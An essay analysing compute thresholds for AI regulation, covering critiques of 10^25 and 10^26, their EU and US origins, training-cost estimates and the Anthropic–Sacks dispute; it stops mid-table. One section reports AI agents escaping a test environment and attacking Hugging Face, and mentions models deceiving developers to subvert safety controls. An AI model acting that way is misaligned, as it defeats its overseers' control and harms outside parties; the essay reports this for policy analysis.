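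Round numbers are also easy to state and remember. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the whole test for a general-purpose model, 10^23 and the kinds of output included, in one sentence. Round numbers also help separate legislatures settle on the same threshold, since two drafters who have never spoken are more likely to both choose 10^26 than 4 × 10^25. Three American states now use 10^26, and nearly all the proposals that Pistillo and colleagues collect use whole powers of ten, from a ban on training above 10^24 to a reporting duty at 10^27.

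None of the four works explicitly argues for setting thresholds in powers of ten. The closest is a footnote in which Heim and Koessler advise the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", so that its wording would match the American order and the two systems could work together. The recommendation concerned only the unit, and the thresholds remained a factor of ten apart. Using powers of ten gives legislators fewer thresholds to choose from, but if two legislatures choose differently, their thresholds will differ by at least a factor of ten.

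Lawmakers in other fields set workable thresholds that aren't powers of ten. The EU's Digital Services Act, one of the precedents Heim and Koessler cite for a first filter that takes little effort to apply, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. That figure is as easy to apply as 10 million or 100 million would be, and there is a reason for it, since it is about a tenth of the EU's population.

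## The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

Some critics who call 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary mean that nobody has published a derivation of the figure. Some mean that nothing happens to a model when its training compute passes the figure, so a model just above it is no more dangerous than one just below. The word can also mean that another figure would have worked as well. A number can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not in another. For example, engineers can derive a speed limit from stopping distances, even though nothing happens to a car at exactly 50 kilometres an hour, and a figure picked at random could happen to mark the point where a danger begins.

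### What the critics object to

Ben Horowitz, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of this objection in mid-2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from that September, quotes his question about the 10^26 threshold: "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" His point is that nobody can tell whether a model will do harm from the fact that it passes the threshold. He also objected to limits on how much mathematics people may do, but the bill required safety measures above the threshold rather than setting a maximum. In the same story, Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, was less critical. He thought the compute metric had emerged in good faith but was already going out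 of date because developers were doing more with smaller models.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, complains most directly that nobody derived the figures. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she writes that none of the policies with a compute threshold justifies 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. She also argues that nobody can point to a change in risk at those amounts. She wants a justification because she thinks the choice of number matters. If the threshold is too low, she says, regulators will have too many models to examine, and if it is too high it becomes "decorative".

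Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws heavily on Hooker's essay, argues mainly that capability depends on more than compute, and risk on more than capability. It compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, which can be the same for a refrigerator and a dangling live wire. It contrasts them with thresholds that work, such as the one for low birth weight, where good evidence shows a direct or linear link between the measure and the harm.

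But a linear relationship has no jump in it. The usual threshold for low birth weight is 2,500 grams, and a baby of 2,490 grams is hardly worse off than one of 2,510. So Cohere can't really be asking for a sudden change at the threshold. AI regulators do lack the kind of curve doctors have, which shows roughly how much risk there is on either side of the line. The lack of a curve is a better objection than Horowitz's, and harder to answer.

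Gupta, Walker and colleagues make the objection most bluntly in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). They call 10^26 arbitrary and say that such thresholds have no basis in outcomes or technical reality. This criticism covers both the lack of a derivation for the number and the lack of any change in a model that crosses it. They want regulators to examine the data a model has seen as well as the model itself.

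None of these critics argues at length that another figure would have worked as well. The best support for that idea comes from a defender of the threshold, Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047. He wrote to Andreessen Horowitz that the 10^26 threshold excluded many models already known to be unable to cause critical harm. That is a reason to set the threshold above the largest tested models, but any figure slightly above them would do. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute backed the bill, conceded to the Associated Press that thresholds may not capture exactly what regulators want, but he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

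### Small models that beat large ones

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model, easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. Hooker also plots scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 to 77.15 per cent in about two years, and they overtook a growing number of larger models. Those scores probably overstate the newer models' abilities somewhat. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, replaced its tests in June 2024, partly because some models showed signs of having been trained on the questions.

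These comparisons use parameters, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Gupta and colleagues list Falcon 180B at 3.8 × 10^24, so Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's compute with less than a twentieth of its parameters. BLOOM has more parameters than Llama 3 8B but took less compute, 3.9 × 10^23 operations, because its developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens.

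A model winning with a fifth of its rival's compute still supports Hooker's argument. But the two models differ by about 0.7 of an order of magnitude and both are well below 10^25, so the result doesn't show that models below the European threshold could match the best ones above it. Transformer accepted in 2024 that smaller models sometimes win, but argued that the frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

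The evidence from Gupta and colleagues is weaker. They compare two models on a standard test of picking out objects in images, where UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 and Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. This is one narrow task, but the thresholds are for models with a wide range of uses. Gupta and colleagues also show that image classifiers improved from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent accuracy in under a year while the operations they needed fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. Those are the operations for processing one image, which no threshold counts, and a training run takes vastly more.

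Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Regulators would need to know which abilities appear at which amounts of compute, but scaling laws predict only loss. She notes that researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude, but other abilities have been erratic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and that performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-hundredth of the European threshold. Other abilities jumped at other amounts, and in other models. Sudden changes may well happen, then, but a single threshold can't mark them all.

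Hooker's most direct test of a threshold concerns biology. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others came within a factor of ten. Hooker saw no sign that these models posed a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. Galactica-120B can also work with biological sequences, but the lower threshold would probably not have applied to it because biology wasn't the main part of its training data.

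### What has changed since 2024

Some of these objections are now out of date. Hooker pointed out that no deployed model met the American criterion, so the threshold dealt only with future risks. That is no longer true, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, has estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. In Europe, the worry is now that the threshold will cover too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Hooker also complained that nobody had said how to count operations, for example in a mixture of experts, but the European Commission's guidelines have since settled most of those questions for Europe.

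Her main claim has held up better, and there is now stronger evidence for it than any she had. In DeepSeek's own technical report, DeepSeek-V3 outperforms Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though it used less than a tenth as much compute. The presumption of systemic risk applies to the weaker model, because Llama is above the European threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's argument and lists ways to get around a training threshold. Developers can use more compute when the model answers, train a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, or fine-tune an existing model with little compute. These methods all weaken the link between the threshold and the danger, and would weaken it just as much if the threshold had been 3 × 10^25.

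### Where 10^26 came from

The figure of 10^26 was in circulation before any government adopted it. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential proposal for overseeing the most capable models. They suggested that one simple approach would be to treat any foundation model above some amount of compute as potentially dangerous, and they gave the figure as an illustration ("for example 10^26 FLOP"). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the European negotiations, quotes this passage. Gupta and colleagues list the same figure for a 2023 document by Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation.

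When President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, the largest known model was GPT-4, trained with about a fifth of 10^26 operations. That estimate came from outsiders, because OpenAI had published no figure. Other leading models were much smaller. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, took an estimated 3.9 × 10^24 operations.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes two aims among the proposals of the time. Some people wanted to cover existing models, which meant a threshold of about 10^25. Others wanted to cover only models bigger than any in use, and suggested 10^26 or 10^27. Biden's figure fits the second aim, which explains why it was set above GPT-4 but not why it was 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 or 10^27, which were also above GPT-4.

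The order's definition of a covered model mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. So Hooker's demand that governments say which risks concern them is a little unfair to the United States. Her other point still holds, because the order doesn't connect those dangers to its threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How Europe arrived at 10^25

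The European figure is better documented, and it changed by a factor of ten in just over a week. On 28 November 2023 the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise text for the last round of negotiations. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), started the presumption of high-impact capabilities at 10^26. It started a second presumption, about a model's reach in the market, at 10,000 registered business users, also a power of ten. The covering note describes both thresholds but gives no reason for the size of either.

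The next version, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), is dated 6 December and has 10^25 in the same clause. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the new figure a day later, and the negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the range under discussion as 10^21 to 10^26. GPT-3, from 2020, had used about three hundred times as much compute as the low end of that range.

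Commission officials suggested at a briefing afterwards that the threshold was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to a TechCrunch report from that month, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They added that lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. Cohere quotes a similar explanation from the Commission's published answers to questions, which say that the figure approximates the compute used for the most advanced models to date and that nobody yet understands the capabilities of models above it well enough.

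The Commission did give a justification for 10^25, based on where the leading models stood, and its account of them was about right. Hacker (2023), a law professor who commented the day after the deal, knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others above the threshold, and thought it too high for that reason. But the Commission's justification concerns how models rank against each other and doesn't explain why risk becomes systemic at 10^25.

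The published drafts don't show who proposed the change from 10^26 to 10^25, or what argument persuaded the others. It is also unclear how much the American order mattered. Hooker cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said that the order's initial values had great "signaling power", and she thinks they probably influenced the Europeans. The timing is consistent with this, since the presidency's draft with 10^26 came four weeks after the order. But the draft's covering note doesn't mention the order, and the Europeans then chose a different number.

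### Proposed caps from 10^24 to 10^27

People who want to forbid large training runs disagree even more widely about the figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, cap training compute. They are by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

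| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Computing speed forbidden above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | none given | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

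The caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and every figure in operations is a whole power of ten. The only figure in the table that isn't is a count of 16 chips, perhaps because people can picture chips more easily than operations.

Different aims could explain part of the spread. A cap of 10^24 is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so it would forbid developers from repeating training runs they completed years ago. A cap of 10^27 leaves room above every model from 2023 and 2024. But the papers' titles suggest that their aims differ less than their caps. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, and Aguirre wants to close the gates to it. They could still differ about how much compute superintelligence would need or how wide a safety margin to leave, and nobody has good evidence on either question. Aguirre and Miotti and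 colleagues both propose a cap of 10^27 but set different limits on cluster speed. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit would reach the cap in about four months, while one running at Miotti's would take over three years.

Such a cap could be based on what inspectors could enforce, which doesn't require predicting what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors could detect most hidden facilities of about 10,000 H100 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They don't turn this into a threshold, but a rough calculation is possible. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A cheat with 1,000 chips, which would be hard to find, could pass 10^24 in a month. If facilities are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones of up to 100,000 chips, which raises the yearly figure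 to 1.3 × 10^27. A cap derived this way would have a reason behind it, although it would depend on guesses about utilisation and how long a cheat would be willing to train, and it wouldn't be a round number.

### Lines that nobody can place exactly

An old legal reply to the charge of arbitrariness comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). The US Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages that exempted loans due within five years, because the majority saw no relevant difference between the loans on either side of the line. Holmes wrote that the law distinguishes night from day and childhood from maturity, and somebody has to choose the point where one becomes the other. Any such point looks arbitrary when viewed alone, and a point slightly to either side would do nearly as well. Since no logic can fix it precisely,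 Holmes argued, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

This argument answers the complaint that nothing changes in a model at 10^26, since nothing changes in a person at midnight before an eighteenth birthday either. It also answers the complaint that another figure would have served, as long as that figure is nearby. Whether a factor of ten counts as nearby is debatable. It would be absurd for an age of majority, but at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, it amounts to about twenty months of progress in the largest training runs. It is harder to call 10^21 and 10^26 nearby, because they are five powers of ten apart.

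Holmes's reply is weaker against the complaint that nobody has given grounds for the figure. It excuses legislators from proving that the line belongs at one exact point, but they still need some idea of where a reasonable mark would be. Everyone agrees that noon is day and midnight is night, so dusk must lie somewhere between. With compute, people broadly agree that models trained with very little are harmless, but they disagree about whether models trained with the most are dangerous, or whether compute is what makes them so. Hooker disputes that compute separates safe models from dangerous ones, so an argument about where to draw the line doesn't answer her objection.

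American law also requires more justification from agencies than Holmes required from legislatures. Hooker cites a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted exposure from 10 parts per million to 1, also a factor of ten. The Court set the new limit aside because the agency had not shown a significant risk at the old limit. That requirement does not apply to the three state legislatures that wrote 10^26 into their statutes.

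*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal commentary, accepts a version of Holmes's point. It argues that if a rule applies only to certain models, developers need clear criteria, and a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty. It then calls for care in choosing which quantity the threshold measures. That choice seems the right thing to argue about, because a clear threshold does not make up for measuring the wrong quantity.

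### One in a million

Regulators have used an unexplained power of ten before. For decades American agencies have used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, or 10^-6, as a benchmark for chemicals in food, water and soil. In *The Myth of 10^-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), Kathryn Kelly traced the benchmark to a 1961 proposal by two scientists at the National Cancer Institute, who had suggested one in a hundred million as a level of virtual safety. The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 and settled on one in a million in 1977. Kelly concluded that the number was originally arbitrary, and that the agency had meant it as a screening level for risks close enough to zero to ignore.

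The 10^-6 limit on cancer risk closely resembles compute thresholds in some respects. Nobody derived it, nothing special happens at that level of risk, and the officials who chose it changed the figure by a factor of a hundred before settling on it, yet it has been useful. But 10^-6 is itself a level of risk, so people can argue about whether they would tolerate one extra cancer per million people. Toxicologists can then calculate a permitted dose from a dose-response curve, although the curve is uncertain. To do the same for AI, a regulator would choose a tolerable chance of catastrophe and calculate the corresponding number of operations, but no one has a curve relating the two.

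Kelly's history also shows how a rough screening number can become a fixed standard. People came to treat 10^-6 as the definition of acceptable risk, even at contaminated sites, which the Food and Drug Administration had never considered. Something similar has happened more quickly with 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues gave it as an example, Biden's order used it provisionally, and three states now use it to define a frontier model.

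## The dispute over 10^25 or 10^26

Three American states have set their compute thresholds at 10^26. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure Europe uses. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, thinks 10^25 is far too low because he estimates that the leading models use about 10^27. Both sides accept a power of ten, but they disagree about which developers the rules should cover and, it seems, about how much compute the best models use.

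### What a factor of ten costs

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated what a training run of each size would cost. He assumed that a company rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, trains in 8-bit arithmetic and gets 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and breakdowns, which gives about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

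The peak speed is easy to get wrong. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that figure is doubled for sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that generally doesn't help in training. Clark halved it, and complained that readers can't tell from the data sheet that they should.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic lowers the estimated cost of reaching the thresholds, because the same chip runs at half the speed in 16 bits. Clark also estimated that reaching 10^26 on Nvidia's older A100 chip would cost $119 million, without the allowance for failures. The table adds the allowance to that figure and extends each estimate to 10^27. Its last row scales up the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the main training of DeepSeek-V3.

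| Assumptions | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, $2 an hour, 40 per cent of peak, half extra for failures (Clark) | $10 million | $104 million | $1.0 billion |
| A100, 16-bit, $0.80 an hour, 60 per cent of peak, half extra for failures | $18 million | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| H100, 16-bit, otherwise as in the first row | $21 million | $208 million | $2.1 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, scaled up, at $2 an hour | $16 million | $161 million | $1.6 billion |

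The estimates differ by a factor of two, while the cost rises about tenfold from one column to the next. A well-funded startup can afford $10 or $20 million for a training run of 10^25 operations. Far fewer companies can afford $100 or $200 million for a run of 10^26, and a run of 10^27 costs more than $1 billion.

### Clark's prediction about Europe

Clark predicted from these prices that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated when drafting the AI Act. He reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French developer Mistral was one of them.

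Clark was right about the number of systems. In December 2023, Hacker knew of at most a handful of models above 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, also above the threshold, was released four months after Clark wrote. By June 2025, two months before the European duties began to apply, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above the threshold.

The prediction about companies is harder to check because large developers release several models a year, so 30 models might come from a dozen companies. The EU's expectations are also hard to determine, since its lawmakers hadn't considered particular models.

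Clark thought this would burden governments, which would need people to interpret the test results of every model above the threshold. A low threshold creates that work even if all the extra models it covers turn out to be harmless.

Two and a half years later, Clark's company, Anthropic, proposed the same 10^25 threshold that he had expected to catch so many. This does not contradict his prediction, because he said that 10^25 would surprise the Europeans, not that it was the wrong figure. Anthropic's proposal also includes a condition on company size, which the European rule lacks.

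### Anthropic's case for 10^25

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, and by October a draft federal bill based on it was circulating in Congress. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says the framework would cover only developers that train very large models and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. The draft bill classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

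Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report on new models and notify the Department of Commerce of major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model might soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts adds that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could displace parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that use the 10^26 threshold.

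Heim and Koessler thought stricter duties called for a higher threshold. Anthropic's draft has stricter duties than California's current law but a threshold ten times lower, which is reasonable only because of the draft's condition on company size. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American bills often pair a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue. The EU uses a lower threshold and no such test. Anthropic took its compute figure from the EU and its size test from the American states.

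Anthropic's best evidence is the disclosure in December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. If that is right, a law that defines frontier models by 10^26 excludes most of the models released that year by one of the developers it was meant to cover. A single larger model would still make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. But the law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. Anthropic could release a model below 10^26 without a report because it wouldn't count as a frontier model.

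An earlier disclosure is consistent with this. In February 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By Clark's conversion, $30 million buys about 3 × 10^25 operations.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and no accounting method, so the statement is hard to use. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24. If most of the models are above 5 × 10^25, a threshold set there would cover them without going down a full power of ten. If many are below 10^25, Anthropic's own proposal would miss them too.

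The method matters because the state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose Anthropic pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If later training makes up a fifth of the total, as Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek's R1, the total is exactly 10^26. "Most" is also imprecise when a company sells models in several sizes, because the small ones could make up the majority while the largest is well above 10^26.

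The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that lawmakers may then need to act again. Lawmakers nonetheless narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue condition for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

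### Whether 10^26 let the Hugging Face attack through

McCandlish also relied on a California report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", saying it found that the 10^26 threshold alone had left incidents such as the Hugging Face attack out of scope. In that attack, in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. California's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, dated 16 November, in consultation with the state's emergency services office and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

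*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the attack not to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason had to do with harm rather than compute, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), which says developers must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On that account, the attack would not have had to be reported even if the model behind it had been trained with 10^27 operations.

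Compute could still have mattered through a category that CalMatters leaves out. The National Law Review also lists incidents in which a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls, even if nobody is hurt. Agents that escape a test environment might fit this description, but only if their model counts as a frontier model, which requires passing 10^26. McCandlish's account of the report is therefore plausible, but a lower compute threshold would not by itself have made most incidents of this sort reportable.

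The remedies California is considering mostly concern what counts as an incident. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that includes loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Under the resulting plan, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, usually within two days instead of 15, as Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The list of recommendations CalMatters published in November includes no change to the compute threshold.

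If legislators widen the definition of an incident but keep the threshold at 10^26, the law still won't cover loss of control of models below the threshold, which according to McCandlish include most of the Claude models of 2026. If they lower the threshold but keep the old definition, developers will have to file more transparency reports but still won't have to report most escapes that hurt nobody.

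It isn't clear whether the new standards would apply to smaller AI companies. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California promises mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. This will have to be settled soon, because Newsom said in late November that the administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

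### Sacks's case for a higher figure

Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft on 17 October 2026 in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

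Suppose that testing, reporting and outside evaluation cost a developer $5 million a year, an invented but plausible amount. At Clark's prices, that is a quarter to a half of the $10 to $20 million cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, but only half of one per cent of the $1 billion cost of a run of 10^27. A rule that treats both developers alike therefore gives the larger one an advantage, even if that is not the intention. Sacks has also argued that developers of smaller, focused models put pressure on the big laboratories by offering lower prices and quicker responses. Some of that competition might disappear if the small developers had to pay for safeguards meant for much larger systems.

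Scott Wiener defended 10^26 on the grounds that it left out models already known to be incapable of critical harm. The same reasoning supports a higher threshold. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, has been in use since 2023, and anyone has been able to download Llama 3.1 405B since 2024. Neither has caused a catastrophe. If experience with a model is a reason to exempt others trained with the same compute, the threshold should rise as experience accumulates. But a developer in 2026 can get more out of 10^25 operations than OpenAI could in 2023, so GPT-4's record is weaker evidence about a new model trained with as much compute.

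In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado also argues that the legal definition should change. Maldonado warns that too broad a definition would subject relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation, but accepts that it can also be too narrow.

Sacks's objection fails for almost all of today's startups because of the size test, at least if Congress keeps the test. Under Anthropic's framework, a startup with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the rules however large its model, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Baker Botts describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

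Sacks's objection is more careful than that, however, because he wrote "eventually". The framework's revenue threshold is $500 million a year from AI. A company that earns $50 million and triples its revenue every year would pass that threshold in just over two years, while the price of 10^25 operations falls. If neither threshold changes, the rules will reach companies that nobody now regards as frontier developers.

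I don't think this gets Sacks all the way to most of Silicon Valley, though.

 

A company has to meet both conditions, and one that builds its products on other developers' models never trains a model near 10^25 FLOP. A company with $500 million in AI revenue can pay for an audit. Over time, the burden would fall on medium-sized technology companies that train their own large models, a narrower group than Sacks suggests.

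His objection is stronger in Europe, where no size test protects small providers. The European Commission could respond without a new law, because Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the threshold by delegated act.

### Who stands to gain

The parties to this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic can afford compliance better than most of its rivals. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the company's share offering in November valued it at $1.3 trillion, and quotes a public statement accusing it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement's signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, who agree on little else. Amodei (2026) maintains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial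 lead for its mission. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's models, lowering the threshold would also bring more of them under the rules.

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm that invests in startups, which benefit if the rules don't apply to them. He therefore has as much reason to place the frontier high as Anthropic has to place the threshold low, and the figures from both need checking.

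### How much compute the leading models use

Sacks's 10^27 and McCandlish's "less than 10^26" look contradictory, but both could be true. Sacks was talking about the leading models and McCandlish about most of one company's releases. The public evidence is thin:

| Model | Training compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta |
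| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | below 10^26 | Anthropic, to Mollick |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10^26 | McCandlish |
| Leading models (November 2026) | about 10^27 | Sacks, as EconoTimes reports |

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26, is half of Sacks's figure. If the largest run had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached 10^27 around January 2026 and about 3.6 × 10^27 by December, so Sacks's figure is believable for the largest runs and may be low. An outside estimate like this can easily be off by a factor of three, but a third of 5 × 10^26 would still be above the American threshold.

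The most capable models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute, however. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this.

Sacks and McCandlish therefore disagree less about the size of the largest runs than about what it implies for the threshold. If the models below 10^26 are clearly weaker than those near 10^27, Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 covers many models that aren't at the frontier. If some of them are nearly as capable, the existing American threshold misses models that its drafters would have wanted to cover. Finding out would require comparing the training compute of individual models with their test results, but the companies that sell closed models rarely publish their compute totals.

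The European Commission is better placed than the public to make that comparison. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 condition, and must record the training compute in technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. For models on the European market, officials could obtain totals from Anthropic and its competitors, all counted under the same guidelines.

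## The case for measuring something other than training compute

Anthropic and Sacks disagree about the number, but both state it in training operations. Others would measure money, the size of the company, what the model can do, or the compute used to run it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible measures into four groups: properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's results on tests, and its impact once people use it. It puts training compute in the cost group, next to money. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

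Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with a rule's purpose when choosing what to measure. They would use headcount or revenue for a rule meant to spare startups, and tests of hacking ability for one meant to prevent cyberattacks. They then ask when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Training compute is known early, while the alternatives mostly fit a rule's purpose better but become known later or are harder to check.

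### The cost of a training run

SB 1047 at first applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that as computing got cheaper, the bill would come to cover far more than frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes the $100 million as the cost of using a model, but the bill's threshold was for the cost of training one.

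A model had to meet both conditions, and the price of computing determined which was harder to meet. In the estimate, Clark assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations in that hour. The table keeps that speed and varies the price, and all prices other than $2 are hypothetical.

| Rent for an H100, per hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Condition that is harder to meet |
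|---|---|---|
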